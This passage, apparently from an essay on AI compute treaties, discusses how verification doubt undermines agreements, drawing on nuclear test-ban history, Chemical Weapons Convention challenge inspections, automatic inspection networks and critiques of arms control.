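Any filter leaves A with less evidence, and the treaty's opponents in A can use the remaining doubt to argue against it. Daley explains how, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification.

In the debates over a nuclear test ban, scientists knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Whether it could do so secretly depended on the geology and on whether satellites would spot the digging. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and said that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what would happen to a country that got caught. Choosing between these positions was a political decision, as was setting the number of inspections in the 1963 talks.

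Daley expects the same argument over AI. Critics could ask whether inspectors would catch a run split among 50 companies, and then one split among 500. Some of these challenges will expose real flaws, and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". If A responds by asking for more access, B will worry more about spying and offer less, which leaves more doubt for the next round. Daley thinks better sensors could speed up this cycle, because they would also be better for spying.

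In the model, unresolved doubt raises $q$. A new president who wants to leave doesn't need proof that B cheated if the inspectors admitted in their last report that they couldn't rule it out. This is an argument from history, and Daley doesn't measure how often doubt, rather than plain hostility, has caused an agreement to fail.

He proposes that both sides test evasion methods together before their positions harden, using agreed assumptions about cheating and publishing the uncertainty in the results. There is a precedent in the international Group of Scientific Experts, which developed ideas that negotiators later used in the 1996 test ban's monitoring system, but its work took two decades, which would be far too long for AI.

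### Inspections that nobody has to request

Doubt lasts longer if nobody dares to ask for an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. That is a much lower bar than the consensus in Scher and colleagues' draft. Yet no member used the right in the convention's first 25 years, even though Syria was hiding chemical weapons during that time.

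Andersson Sundén and colleagues want automatic inspections for this reason. A network monitoring electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing would trigger an inspection when it detected anything unusual.

Of the 33 treaties compared, the multilateral ones use inspectors from an international body in 47.4% of their compliance mechanisms, and the bilateral ones in 4.9%. International inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom the parties send to each other. But all ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and sensors are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. A and B could combine the two approaches by having an international body run the cameras and promising not to hide the site from satellites.

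The comparison covers what negotiators wrote down and doesn't show which mechanisms survived a crisis or detected cheating. It came out of a two-day research event, and the published summary gives no figures for the claim that states avoid accusing countries with powerful allies, though the silence under the chemical convention does support it.

Automatic inspections would help most when A's government is distracted, because no minister would have to decide to order them, though B's guards would still have to let the inspectors in. Their main weakness is false alarms. If the network took one reading a day from each of 100 data centres and wrongly flagged one reading in a thousand, it would trigger about 37 needless inspections a year. Scher and colleagues' draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country. A flagged reading should lead only to an inspection, because if it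 led directly to a penalty, each false alarm could bring down the agreement.

### The case that arms control disappoints

Some critics think this effort is misplaced. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for a US defence think tank, Dodge (2026) reviews a century of agreements and concludes that the United States keeps wrongly assuming that negotiating will improve relations, that rivals will copy its restraint and that they will keep their word. In her view, the United States obeys even the spirit of its treaties, while its adversaries ignore any terms that become inconvenient.

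In the foreword, Keith Payne recalls the strategist Colin Gray's quip, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Gray argued that hostile states can't reach useful agreements and that friendly ones hardly need them. In the model, if $T$ is below $R$, nobody wants to break first and a treaty adds little, while if $T$ is very high, no treaty holds. With $q$ at 20% and the other values as before, an agreement is useful only when $T$ lies between 3 and about 8. Gray was in effect claiming that real rivals almost never fall in that range.

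The record is less one-sided. The INF Treaty led the superpowers to destroy 2,692 missiles, though relations were already improving, as Gray would have predicted. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is a better test because it lasted 30 years, and relations were hostile for most of that time. The Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the United States found in 1983. Dodge can fairly count this as cheating, but the treaty survived. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later took the radar down, giving up what it had gained.

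Dodge also points out that Soviet warhead numbers rose steeply after the agreements of 1972. American numbers did too, because the limits applied to missile launchers and each side fitted more warheads to each missile. This should worry anyone drafting a compute treaty, since a limit on training operations would also restrict a proxy.

Her evidence gives weaker support for a judgment about arms control in general, because she asks mainly whether agreements served the United States, and nobody can observe how many weapons the two sides would have built without them. But her warning about compliance applies directly to B, since a government that values the treaty for its own sake may ignore evidence of cheating so that the treaty survives.

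Payne's remedy is a permanent "Red Team" inside the US government that would look for these errors in every negotiation. The team might well stop A from signing a bad treaty. But it could also regularly give opponents of a good treaty new doubts to raise, unless A's leaders decided beforehand how much doubt they would accept.
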